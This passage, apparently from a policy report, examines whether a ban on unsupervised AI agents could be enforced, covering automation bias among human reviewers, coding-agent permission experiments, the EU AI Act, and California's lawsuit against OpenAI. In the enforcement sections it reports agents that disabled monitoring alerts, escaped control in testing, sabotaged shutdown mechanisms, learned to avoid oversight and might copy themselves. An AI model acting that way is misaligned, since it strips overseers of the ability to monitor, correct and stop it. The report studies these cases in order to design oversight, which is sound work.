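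He then compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the requirements either fail to improve decisions or are extremely hard to meet. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges did overrule software that estimates whether a defendant is dangerous, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing. Explanations of the software's reasoning sometimes increased people's trust in it even when it was wrong. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not eliminate automation bias.

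The judges are an awkward case for a ban. They changed the results, so the software was not acting alone, but Green considers most of their changes harmful. Their involvement would still satisfy a law that only requires a human to have real influence.

Green also warns that a nominal reviewer protects the organisation from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the people who handled the investigation. A ban that exempts supervised systems could have the same effect, because it would give companies a reason to employ someone to take the blame.

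His review covers research up to about 2021, before people used AI agents widely, and the studies do not all agree. In one American county, staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Since then, legislators have kept relying on human oversight, in the European AI Act and Britain's new rule on automated decisions. But courts have become more sceptical, as Uber's defeat in Amsterdam showed.

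### Two experiments with planted mistakes

Newer experiments measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

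The share of mistakes people caught depended mainly on the kind of mistake. They corrected 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 per cent when spotting the mistake required understanding the reporting rules, although those rules were printed on every screen.

Beck and colleagues also tested some popular remedies. Offering half the participants a bonus if their accuracy was in the top tenth made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the bonus was only 75 pence. Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start did not make them better at catching later ones. Participants who had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion rejected fewer of them. As a result, they missed more mistakes but also replaced fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly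 changed. People with a favourable view of AI missed more mistakes than sceptics did.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the second experiment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands on the user's computer. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

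Anthropic published these figures to promote "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks commands in place of the user. The checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

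The testers did much worse than the participants in the emissions study, probably because their jobs differed. The emissions participants only had to check, and about half of what they checked was wrong. The testers were trying to finish a piece of software, and the one dangerous request came among dozens of harmless ones. Someone supervising a good agent at work is in the testers' position, since mistakes are rare and each request interrupts something else. Reviewers may therefore pay less attention when an agent is more reliable.

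Human review can also work well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court issues when the defendant doesn't respond. An AI assistant that pointed them to relevant passages raised their accuracy by 6.0 per cent and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. The assistant helped them find the evidence, whereas people answering a permission request have to trust a proposal. Software that showed the contract next to the invoice would help the clerk in the same way.

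### 1.2 seconds per claim

In the best-known example of nominal review, the reviewers were doctors. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that software at the American health insurer Cigna compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which the company would pay for the treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, one of Cigna's doctors signed the refusal, usually as part of a batch. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 refusals took ten seconds.

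Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later press release, Cigna (2023) said that the process used simple software to match codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". According to the company, the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and most claims were paid automatically. It said that the refusals made up less than 1 per cent of all claims and came after treatment, so no patient went without care. The press release does not include how long the doctors spent on each claim.

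Cigna's points about cost and scale suggest that the harm was limited, but they don't show that anyone reviewed the refusals. Whether the software counts as AI doesn't change this. The doctors had the authority to approve a claim and the competence to judge it, but according to former employees, they did not see the patient's file, and the company sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their cases. Their qualifications were of little use without information, time or any incentive to disagree.

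Doctors at Cigna also faced time pressure when deciding whether to authorise treatments in advance. A later report by the same two news organisations, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes a target of four minutes per decision. The doctors complained that they could not do the job well in that time.

A right to appeal did not make up for the missing review. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. One who did was a doctor whose employer's plan refused to pay $350 for a blood test. He lost his first appeal and won seven months after the test, when an outside reviewer read his records.

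### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide the most data on how people behave when they can choose how closely to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without approving any step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Anthropic was studying its own product, and people who liked the agent enough to use it hundreds of times may have been more trusting from the start.

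Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, these users move from in the loop to on the loop.

That may be true of some users, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety checks. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or correct it (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to continue alone. The study does not report how often someone watching stopped a harmful action.

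Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest (87 per cent), although complex tasks leave more room for mistakes.

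By August, Anthropic had more evidence that users were approving commands out of habit. Users accepted 97 per cent of permission requests. That proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless, but a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submitted before starting work. Some of those rejections were surely about taste, not safety, but people do seem to think harder about a plan than about a command late in a long series. Lawmakers who want human judgement might get more of it by requiring approval of the plan.

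Anthropic instead made the automated checker the default for most individual users and small teams. A ban on actions without human approval would outlaw that default, even though the checker stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the human testers did. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion, argues that laws should not require people to approve every action and should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Its experiment supports not requiring approval for every action, since the human testers caught so few dangerous commands, but the company has not shown that human monitoring catches more.

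### How many reviewers would it take?

Reviewing every action is expensive, even when the reviewers are alert. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a proper check takes 45 seconds. Checking them all takes two and a half hours of work for each hour the agent runs, so the company needs 2.5 reviewers per agent. If the agent runs day and night, it needs 60 hours of review a day, or seven and a half eight-hour shifts, not counting breaks.

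This calculation assumes that the agent works on several tasks at once. If it has to wait for approval before each step, it can take at most 80 actions an hour, however many reviewers the company hires. If it does run tasks in parallel, each reviewer sees only some of the actions, and they may all fail to notice that several harmless-looking steps add up to fraud.

If a company hires only one reviewer for the agent, she has 18 seconds per action. A human still approves every action, but her checks are no longer the ones the company judged necessary.

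Checking a random 5 per cent of actions takes much less time. Each agent needs ten checks an hour, which take seven and a half minutes, so one reviewer can cover eight agents. But the other 95 per cent of actions take effect without a human decision. A single disastrous action has a 5 per cent chance of being reviewed. If the reviewer is no more alert than Anthropic's testers, the overall chance that she stops it is about 0.7 per cent.

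Sampling works better for mistakes that an agent repeats. If it makes the same mistake 50 times, the sample has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one instance. A careful reviewer would probably notice the problem, but most of the damage would already have happened. Sampling is useful quality control, but it does not put a human in the loop for any action outside the sample.

The company could instead have people check only the actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8 per cent of its customers' agent actions. At that rate, an agent would need fewer than two checks an hour, and one reviewer could cover 50 agents. Each check could then take much longer than 45 seconds. However, at this speed, software would have to pick out the irreversible actions, so it alone would determine which decisions a human made.

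### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed general law on human oversight. It applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not normally cover the invoice agent. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The provider must make it possible for the people assigned to oversight to do five things:

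- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover authority, information and competence, but neither sets a minimum time per case or prevents an employer from rewarding speed.

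Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve individual actions. An AI recruitment agent could reject applicants on its own while a trained person monitored it and was able to stop it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

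None of this binds companies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus package postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

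An auditor could check part of Article 14. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the provision's wording into questions for companies. Some are about automation bias, such as which design choices reduce it and what information the overseer receives. Others cover when it would be appropriate to override the system, whether overseers can adjust a ranking of candidates, and how the company logs reversals.

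These are good questions, but a company could answer most of them with documents. It could show the auditor an on-screen warning, a training course and a working override button, and its recruiters might still accept every ranking. The Act requires overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias but doesn't set a share of errors they must catch, so an auditor has no figure to compare with the results.

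Technical standards could fill that gap. Nannini and colleagues report that the European standard on human oversight was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and that the standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year. They also point out a problem specific to agents: developers train many of them by rewarding success, and an agent trained this way may learn to avoid human oversight if it interferes with earning the reward. An audit of the override button would not show whether an agent had learned to do this.

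### Testing whether the reviewer matters

A law could instead measure what reviewers do, for example through the override rate, the share of the system's proposals that they reject or change. European and British regulators have suggested in guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often.

As with the banks that used SCHUFA's scores, an inspector cannot tell from the override rate alone whether people agree with the software carefully or blindly. Green argues that if software is so bad that people must constantly overrule it, the organisation should improve it or stop using it. A company can also raise its override rate by having the agent propose some absurd payments for the clerk to reject. An inspector would learn more by having an independent expert re-examine a sample of both approvals and refusals.

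Time per case can rule out real review but cannot prove it. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. Longer times show much less, because participants in the emissions study averaged 55 seconds per table whether they got it right or wrong. The average is also easy to manipulate. A clerk who clicks through 99 invoices at one second each and leaves the hundredth open during a 75-minute lunch break averages 46 seconds. An inspector should therefore ask for the time spent on every case. Even then, a company could lock the "approve" button for 45 seconds, and the clerk could look at her phone while she waited.

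An inspector can measure the reviewers' effect most directly by planting errors. The inspector mixes fake bad proposals in with the real ones, makes sure that none of the fakes can take effect, and counts how many the reviewers stop. Airports already test their screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags.

An inspector can tell good reviewers from bad ones with a modest number of planted errors. If a reviewer must catch at least 16 out of 20 to pass, one who normally catches half of all errors has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing, while one who catches 90 per cent passes about 96 per cent of the time. The inspector must also count the good proposals that the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

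Companies could game this test too, especially if they planted the errors themselves. They could plant mistyped amounts, which are easy to notice, and leave out errors that a reviewer could spot only by knowing the contract. They could also run the test early in the shift, warn the staff, or assign their best reviewer that day. Someone outside the company would therefore have to choose the errors and the timing. Even an honest inspector can plant only the mistakes they think of, and an agent may make others.

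A legislature would still have to choose the pass mark. Participants in the emissions study would have met an 80 per cent standard for mistyped figures but fallen far short of it for errors that could be spotted only by knowing the rules. Anthropic's testers would have failed at any plausible standard. If the law treated every system whose reviewers failed as fully autonomous, a ban could cover many products that now have a human in the loop.

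## Could an authority detect and stop violations?

An inspector can test a company's reviewers by planting errors only if she knows that the company runs an agent, and most companies do not have to disclose this. If she finds out, she still has to establish how much the agent did alone, collect evidence that several firms may hold, and stop the activity.

### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

A model's file contains billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The same file can run a chatbot that only answers questions or an agent that pays a company's bills, so an inspector could not tell from the file who approves the payments. The evidence of autonomy is in the permissions of the program that acts on the model's output, and in what the people who work with the system do.

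A system's approval settings and the quality of human review can both change within minutes. A company can turn approvals on for an inspector's visit and off again afterwards. Review can also get worse while the settings stay the same, for instance when a careful clerk falls ill and her replacement approves everything without reading it.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that the basic compliance task for an agent's provider is to make a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An inspector would want the same list, but it goes out of date as soon as someone connects a new tool.

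Training a large model leaves more traces. An AI chip of the kind laboratories were buying in 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 3,000 of them would need about three months to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. Somebody has to buy or rent those chips, house them and supply about four megawatts of electricity. An authority could look for the sales contracts and check the operator's records of what the chips did.

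The largest training runs are easier to detect than one just above the threshold, which uses four megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. Finding a training run shows only that somebody is building a powerful model. A finished agent needs a small share of one server, or a good desktop computer if its model is small, and it uses about the same electricity whether or not a human approves its actions.

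### Six places to enforce a ban

An authority could place duties on the firms that supply the agent or deal with it, as well as on the company that uses it. Some suppliers offer an API, a connection through which a customer's program sends requests to a model on the supplier's servers.

| Where | What an authority could see | Who would be bound | How a violator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip sales, buildings, electricity use | Chip makers and data-centre operators | Rent chips abroad or spread the work over several sites |
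| Model developers | Training records, test results, use of their own products | A small number of known companies | Test in secret or move the work abroad |
| Cloud and API providers | Customer accounts, and the number and timing of requests | Providers with servers or customers in the country | Change provider or run a model on one's own computer |
| Agent software | Published code and its default settings | Publishers and sites that host code | Copy the code and delete the approval step |
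| Deployers | Permissions, logs and staff | Every organisation that uses an agent | Change the settings before a visit, or hire a nominal approver |
| Websites, banks and app stores | The agent's actions as they arrive | Mostly firms with local offices or licences | Let the agent log in as its user |

There are few enough chip makers and developers for an authority to know them all, but they are poorly placed to tell whether a person approves a system's actions, such as a clerk approving a payment. The organizations that deploy the systems do know this, but there are far too many of them to inspect regularly.

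Perez describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the security bypass that worried the government. An authority enforcing a ban on autonomy could meet the same difficulty. It could have a model switched off within hours for everyone who reaches it through the developer, but the developer might be unable to identify the customers whose agents work unsupervised.

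Some researchers would enforce rules in the chip itself. Perez describes proposals for processors that run only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. This could help enforce a limit on training, but it would do little to enforce a ban on autonomy, because the chip performs the same kind of calculations for supervised and unsupervised agents.

Websites and banks see what an agent does. A bank could refuse an unusual payment until a person confirmed it by telephone, whichever model the agent used. For ordinary payments, though, an agent with a clerk's password looks much like the clerk. A website that recognises an agent may have to go to court for the right to exclude it. LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from automatically copying its users' profiles, and the two spent more than five years in court before hiQ accepted a permanent injunction. Perez expects disputes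 over blocking AI agents to begin from cases like that one.

App stores are easier to regulate because a few companies run most of them. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services already require stores to refuse or remove offending apps. But people can also get agents outside app stores, and Perez found no law aimed at the sites where people download models.

### A frontier laboratory

If a ban covered testing, a frontier laboratory could violate it by letting its agents run without effective supervision. The nearest real case is California's investigation of OpenAI, which had an advantage few investigators would have, because the victim, Hugging Face, had already detected the July attack and announced it.

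The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later that month. According to his complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta sued on 16 November, four months after the attack.

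NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has cooperated. No court has tested the allegations.

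California has no ban on autonomy to enforce, so its lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general law. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. A ban would give the state a simpler legal argument, but it would still have to show, for each of the 80 cases, that nobody could have been relied on to intervene, and most of the evidence belongs to OpenAI.

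Some of that evidence may not exist, even if a company hands over every log it has. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Once an authority proves a violation by a laboratory like OpenAI, punishing it is comparatively easy. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The company has its headquarters in San Francisco, a great deal of money, and managers whom a court can hold in contempt.

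### An unsupervised agent in the back office

If a company lets an AI agent pay every invoice without human approval, and the agent pays correctly, nobody outside the company has a reason to investigate. Suspicion might come from a supplier that is paid twice, an accountant who asks who approved an invoice, or a clerk who lost her job to the agent.

Even the company's managers may not know about the violation. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that people in most organisations now use agents without approval, and that directors are often unaware of it. This is its authors' understanding rather than a measurement, but an employee can certainly connect an agent to a mailbox without telling anyone.

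Once an inspector has a company's name and address, her investigation could go quite well. Nannini and colleagues stress that different firms may train the model, sell the agent and use it. This makes it harder to decide who is liable, but it gives the inspector records that the company using the agent cannot edit. The API provider's records could show when the model generated each payment instruction, and the bank's records show when it arrived. If the gap was under two seconds for 2,000 payments in a row, no human read the invoices.

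A longer gap proves little. The comparison also requires that the provider still has its records and is willing to share them. If the provider is abroad, the inspector may have to request the records through a foreign authority and wait months. If the company ran the model on its own server, there is no outside provider to ask.

If the inspector gets the records and proves the violation, the company pays a fine and hires someone to approve payments. She then has to start again with a harder question, which is whether the new approver's role is more than nominal.

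### A person at home

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. If someone installs one on his own computer, adds free agent software and lets it buy and resell concert tickets overnight, no API provider handles his requests and no employee can report him.

The ticket site might notice purchases made at inhuman speed, close his account and pass his details to the authority, which could identify him from his bank card. The investigation would probably stall there, because the purchases do not prove that he was asleep. To find out, the authority would need the logs on his computer, and a judge is unlikely to allow a search of his home over concert tickets.

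If his agent had broken into a hospital's network instead, the police could get a warrant and treat it as an ordinary hacking case. But they would investigate because of the damage, and the lack of supervision would be one more charge. If the agent only sorted his family photographs, no outsider would know. To find such users, an authority would have to monitor private computers, a prospect that troubled Bloomington's mayor when she vetoed the city's ban.

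### Giving agents an identity

All three investigations would be easier if anyone who encountered an agent could tell whose it was. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that there is no registration system for agents and points to those that states use for people, such as birth registers, social security numbers and driving licences.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and Hadfield, 2025) proposes building the missing infrastructure outside the agents, as shared technical systems comparable to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web pages. These systems would attribute an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and remedy harmful actions. For instance, a bank could ask the invoice agent for a digital certificate naming the company responsible for it, and refuse to deal with any agent that had none.

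Businesses already use technical standards for identifying agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, these can show that an agent exists and that somebody gave it access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to authorise what it did. The paper proposes an independent register that ties each agent to an identified legal person, and a way to withdraw the agent's authority. Under the proposal, organisations would admit only registered agents to their systems.

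Registration would help with honest companies and with agents that announce themselves. But the ticket buyer would not register, and his agent would visit the site through an ordinary browser as if it were him. To keep the agent out, the site would have to make every visitor prove that they were human or a registered agent, which would burden millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

A register also doesn't show whether the ban applies to the invoice agent, because it records who is responsible for the agent but not whether a clerk approves its payments. The company could declare this when it registers, but the inspector would then have to check whether the declaration was true. The closest thing in European law is a public database of high-risk AI systems, which covers products rather than each agent in use.

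### Logs, reports and insiders

An authority that cannot watch agents directly depends on records and on reports from people. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems automatically generate. A ban could extend this duty to cover every agent that takes consequential actions. Deployers would have to store the logs where the agent cannot change them, and Perez recommends keeping essential records out of an agent's reach for this reason.

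Some developers must already report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a general limit of 72 hours. Perez notes that neither statute specifies what the receiving office should do with a report, or gives anyone the power to interrupt the model.

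The definitions also leave gaps. Both laws cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer whose agent had quietly read files on a government website could argue that the provision didn't require a report.

Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, since people inside a laboratory know which alerts their managers ignored. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections do not cover an accounts clerk, or an engineer who reports an unsupervised agent that could cause no more harm than a wrong payment. The EU's general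 whistleblower rules apply to any infringement of the AI Act, and a European ban could use them too. A legal right to speak may not be enough, however. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

### Auditors, evaluators and the European Commission

An outside expert with access to a laboratory could notice a violation before it caused damage. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories and giving them the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. The evaluators' rights will depend on contracts with the companies they evaluate, so an authority cannot require companies to grant those rights. The White House accord that six companies signed later that month recommends external auditors but is not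 binding.

Connecticut has gone a little further and put verification into a statute. From 2027 to 2030, a state department may approve up to five independent organisations to assess whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Participation is voluntary, and the verifiers cannot demand access to a company that stays out. Their findings count as evidence only in certain private lawsuits over injury or damaged property. The statute excludes them from enforcement by the state, so the scheme would not help an authority prove that a company had broken a ban.

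The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand access to the model, evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

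The Commission could use these powers against a dangerous model that a laboratory sells in Europe. They would have been much less useful against the July attack, because the agents ran on experimental models in a test, and withdrawing a product from the market doesn't stop a test. The powers also don't apply to the invoice company, which only uses a model. The Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it is dangerous, but an ordinary invoice agent isn't high-risk.

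### What an order to stop has to achieve

Suppose a court orders the invoice company to halt its agent. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control them, and no single intervention stops everything.

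If the API provider stops answering, the program may still carry out payments that the model has already requested. If the company shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program on another one. If the agent loses access to one bank account, it may try another way to move money. Cutting the power could destroy logs that the court needs. None of these steps recovers money that has already been sent.

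An effective order would therefore have to name the activity that must end, such as paying suppliers without approval, and not just the product. It would have to bind every firm whose help is needed, set the order in which they act, and preserve the records. Someone would have to check that the agent had stopped, and the court would have to say when the company could restart it. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that provides for a halt at several places at once. No American AI law in his survey lets an authority halt a running system.

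The firms also need to know that the order is genuine, because saboteurs could exploit a system that obeys anyone who claims authority. In one experiment Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Other agents may not obey. In another experiment, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The researchers had designed that experiment to provoke resistance, and the rate was about 16 per cent in a study with realistic, harmless tasks. A model can interfere only with controls that its program lets it reach, so a court should rely on measures outside the agent's control, such as having the bank cancel the agent's password.

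Perez also had two AI models classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In about 80 per cent of them, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was feasible but missing, agents and physical machines mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, mostly nobody had the legal authority to intervene. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent, so the reasons why stops were missing are less certain than the share of incidents in which nothing stopped the system. The database contains only incidents that somebody made public.

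### Copies and third-party hosts

American regulators have already ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to destroy the models it had developed using its users' face data. The Commission relied on a sworn statement that the company had done so. An outsider could hardly have checked, because a model's file is quick to copy and further training can make a copy difficult to recognise.

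A false sworn statement is a crime, which gives an established company a strong reason to tell the truth but matters much less to the ticket buyer. If he has put a second copy of his agent on a rented server abroad, it will keep buying tickets even after the police seize his computer. The hosting company is not a party to the case and may not know what its customer is running. *Law at the Speed of AI*, citing research that Anthropic published in October, warns that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Investigators might then have to look for copies that no human made.

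Courts have faced a similar problem with botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. American judges have issued emergency orders against unnamed defendants to take down botnets. These orders work only after investigators have found the machines that control the network, and the damage continues in the meantime.

Defenders have relied on voluntary cooperation where no court had power over everyone involved. When the Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant said afterwards that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything". Stopping an agent that uses one company's model, another's server and a third's payment service could require the same kind of cooperation, perhaps within minutes.

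### Foreign providers and open weights

A country can enforce its ban against a foreign company that has an office, customers or money there. If the company has none of these, the authority can try to block the service. China's rules on generative AI provide for this. When a service from outside the mainland breaks them, the internet regulator tells other bodies to take technical measures against it. A democracy could do the same, but users can get around a block, and the authority would have to control what people can reach online.

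Courts disagree about how far their orders should apply outside their own territory. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a different dispute. An order to halt an AI agent everywhere would raise the same question. One country might order a foreign host to stop the agent while a contract under another country's law required the host to keep it running.

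Open-weight models make borders matter even less. They have generally trailed the best closed models by months. If a country made its own laboratories limit what their agents can do alone, its residents could soon download a foreign model of similar ability and remove any restrictions. A court could order the publisher to stop distributing the model, but the publisher could not recall copies already downloaded. A ban would still delay autonomous use of the newest models for some time, which may be worthwhile if those models are the most dangerous, but it would do less about agents that need only last year's abilities.

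### Do imperfect laws still deter?

Supporters of a ban can reply that no law catches everyone who breaks it. Tax authorities audit only a small share of companies, but most large companies still pay roughly what they owe because they have a lot to lose and many employees who might report them.

A fine deters a company if the expected loss exceeds what the company would save by breaking the ban. Suppose the fine for running an unsupervised agent is 2 per cent of annual turnover, and a violator has a 5 per cent chance of being caught each year. A company with a turnover of €500 million risks a €10 million fine, so its expected loss is €500,000 a year. If it would save €300,000 a year by doing without reviewers, it has a financial reason to obey. A firm with a turnover of €2 million has an expected loss of only €2,000 a year and might save €40,000. The authority would have to raise the fine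 more than twentyfold to deter the smaller firm, and that would bankrupt firms for a violation that may have harmed nobody.

Large firms also influence what small ones do. If liability under a ban led the main developers to sell their agents with approvals turned on, thousands of customers would start out within the law without being inspected. Some would switch approvals off, as many users of coding agents already do, but that would leave a record of their choice. Others would keep the default.

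Deterrence also requires an authority willing to act against an important industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, but only after a widely publicized attack.

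## What could a law require instead of a ban?

Several jurisdictions already let cars drive with nobody at the wheel, as long as the company behind them has a licence and the cars keep to certain roads and conditions. That makes licensing the best-tested alternative to a ban on full autonomy. Legislators, scholars and companies have proposed other rules for AI agents: a duty to ensure that systems can be stopped, a person or firm responsible for each agent, liability that increases with autonomy, and limits on particular activities.

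### Licensing a car for certain roads

The driverless taxis now in service are at level 4 on the SAE scale. They may drive themselves only under certain conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. One taxi's domain might be the streets of a single city, at up to 45 miles an hour, in any weather but dense fog. If dense fog forms during a trip, the taxi has to bring itself to a safe stop. The regulator can decide whether a particular car may drive itself on particular roads without having to decide whether full autonomy is acceptable in general.

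Germany, Great Britain and California all use this approach, but they give the humans involved different jobs.

| | Germany (law of 2021) | Great Britain (Automated Vehicles Act 2024) | California (permits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the domain | A federal agency approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the area | The government authorises the vehicle for stated places and circumstances | The company describes the domain, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict it |
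| What humans do during a trip | A technical supervisor, usually somewhere else, can approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off | A person in the car takes over on request, or a licensed operator oversees the trip | Remote staff help cars that get stuck and talk to passengers and police |
| Who answers for the driving | Mainly the vehicle's keeper, who must insure it and appoint the supervisor | The authorised self-driving entity, usually the maker or software developer | The permit holder |

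The German supervisor makes decisions only when a rare problem arises. She doesn't watch the road, so one person can look after several cars. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the only way round crosses a solid line, for example, the car stops, proposes the manoeuvre and waits for her decision.

The British Act comes close to a legal definition of full autonomy. A vehicle "travels autonomously" when its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A ban could borrow that phrase, but companies would then have a strong reason to deny that their systems fit it. Under the Act, carmakers have a reason to admit that a car is autonomous, because they can offer customers legal protection. A person in the driving seat of an authorised car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

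A licence doesn't remove that temptation everywhere. Tesla sells its "Full Self-Driving" system to private owners as driver assistance that they must supervise, so the cars need no autonomous-vehicle permit in California. The British scheme has no enforcement record yet, because the government planned to bring the whole Act into force only in the second half of 2027.

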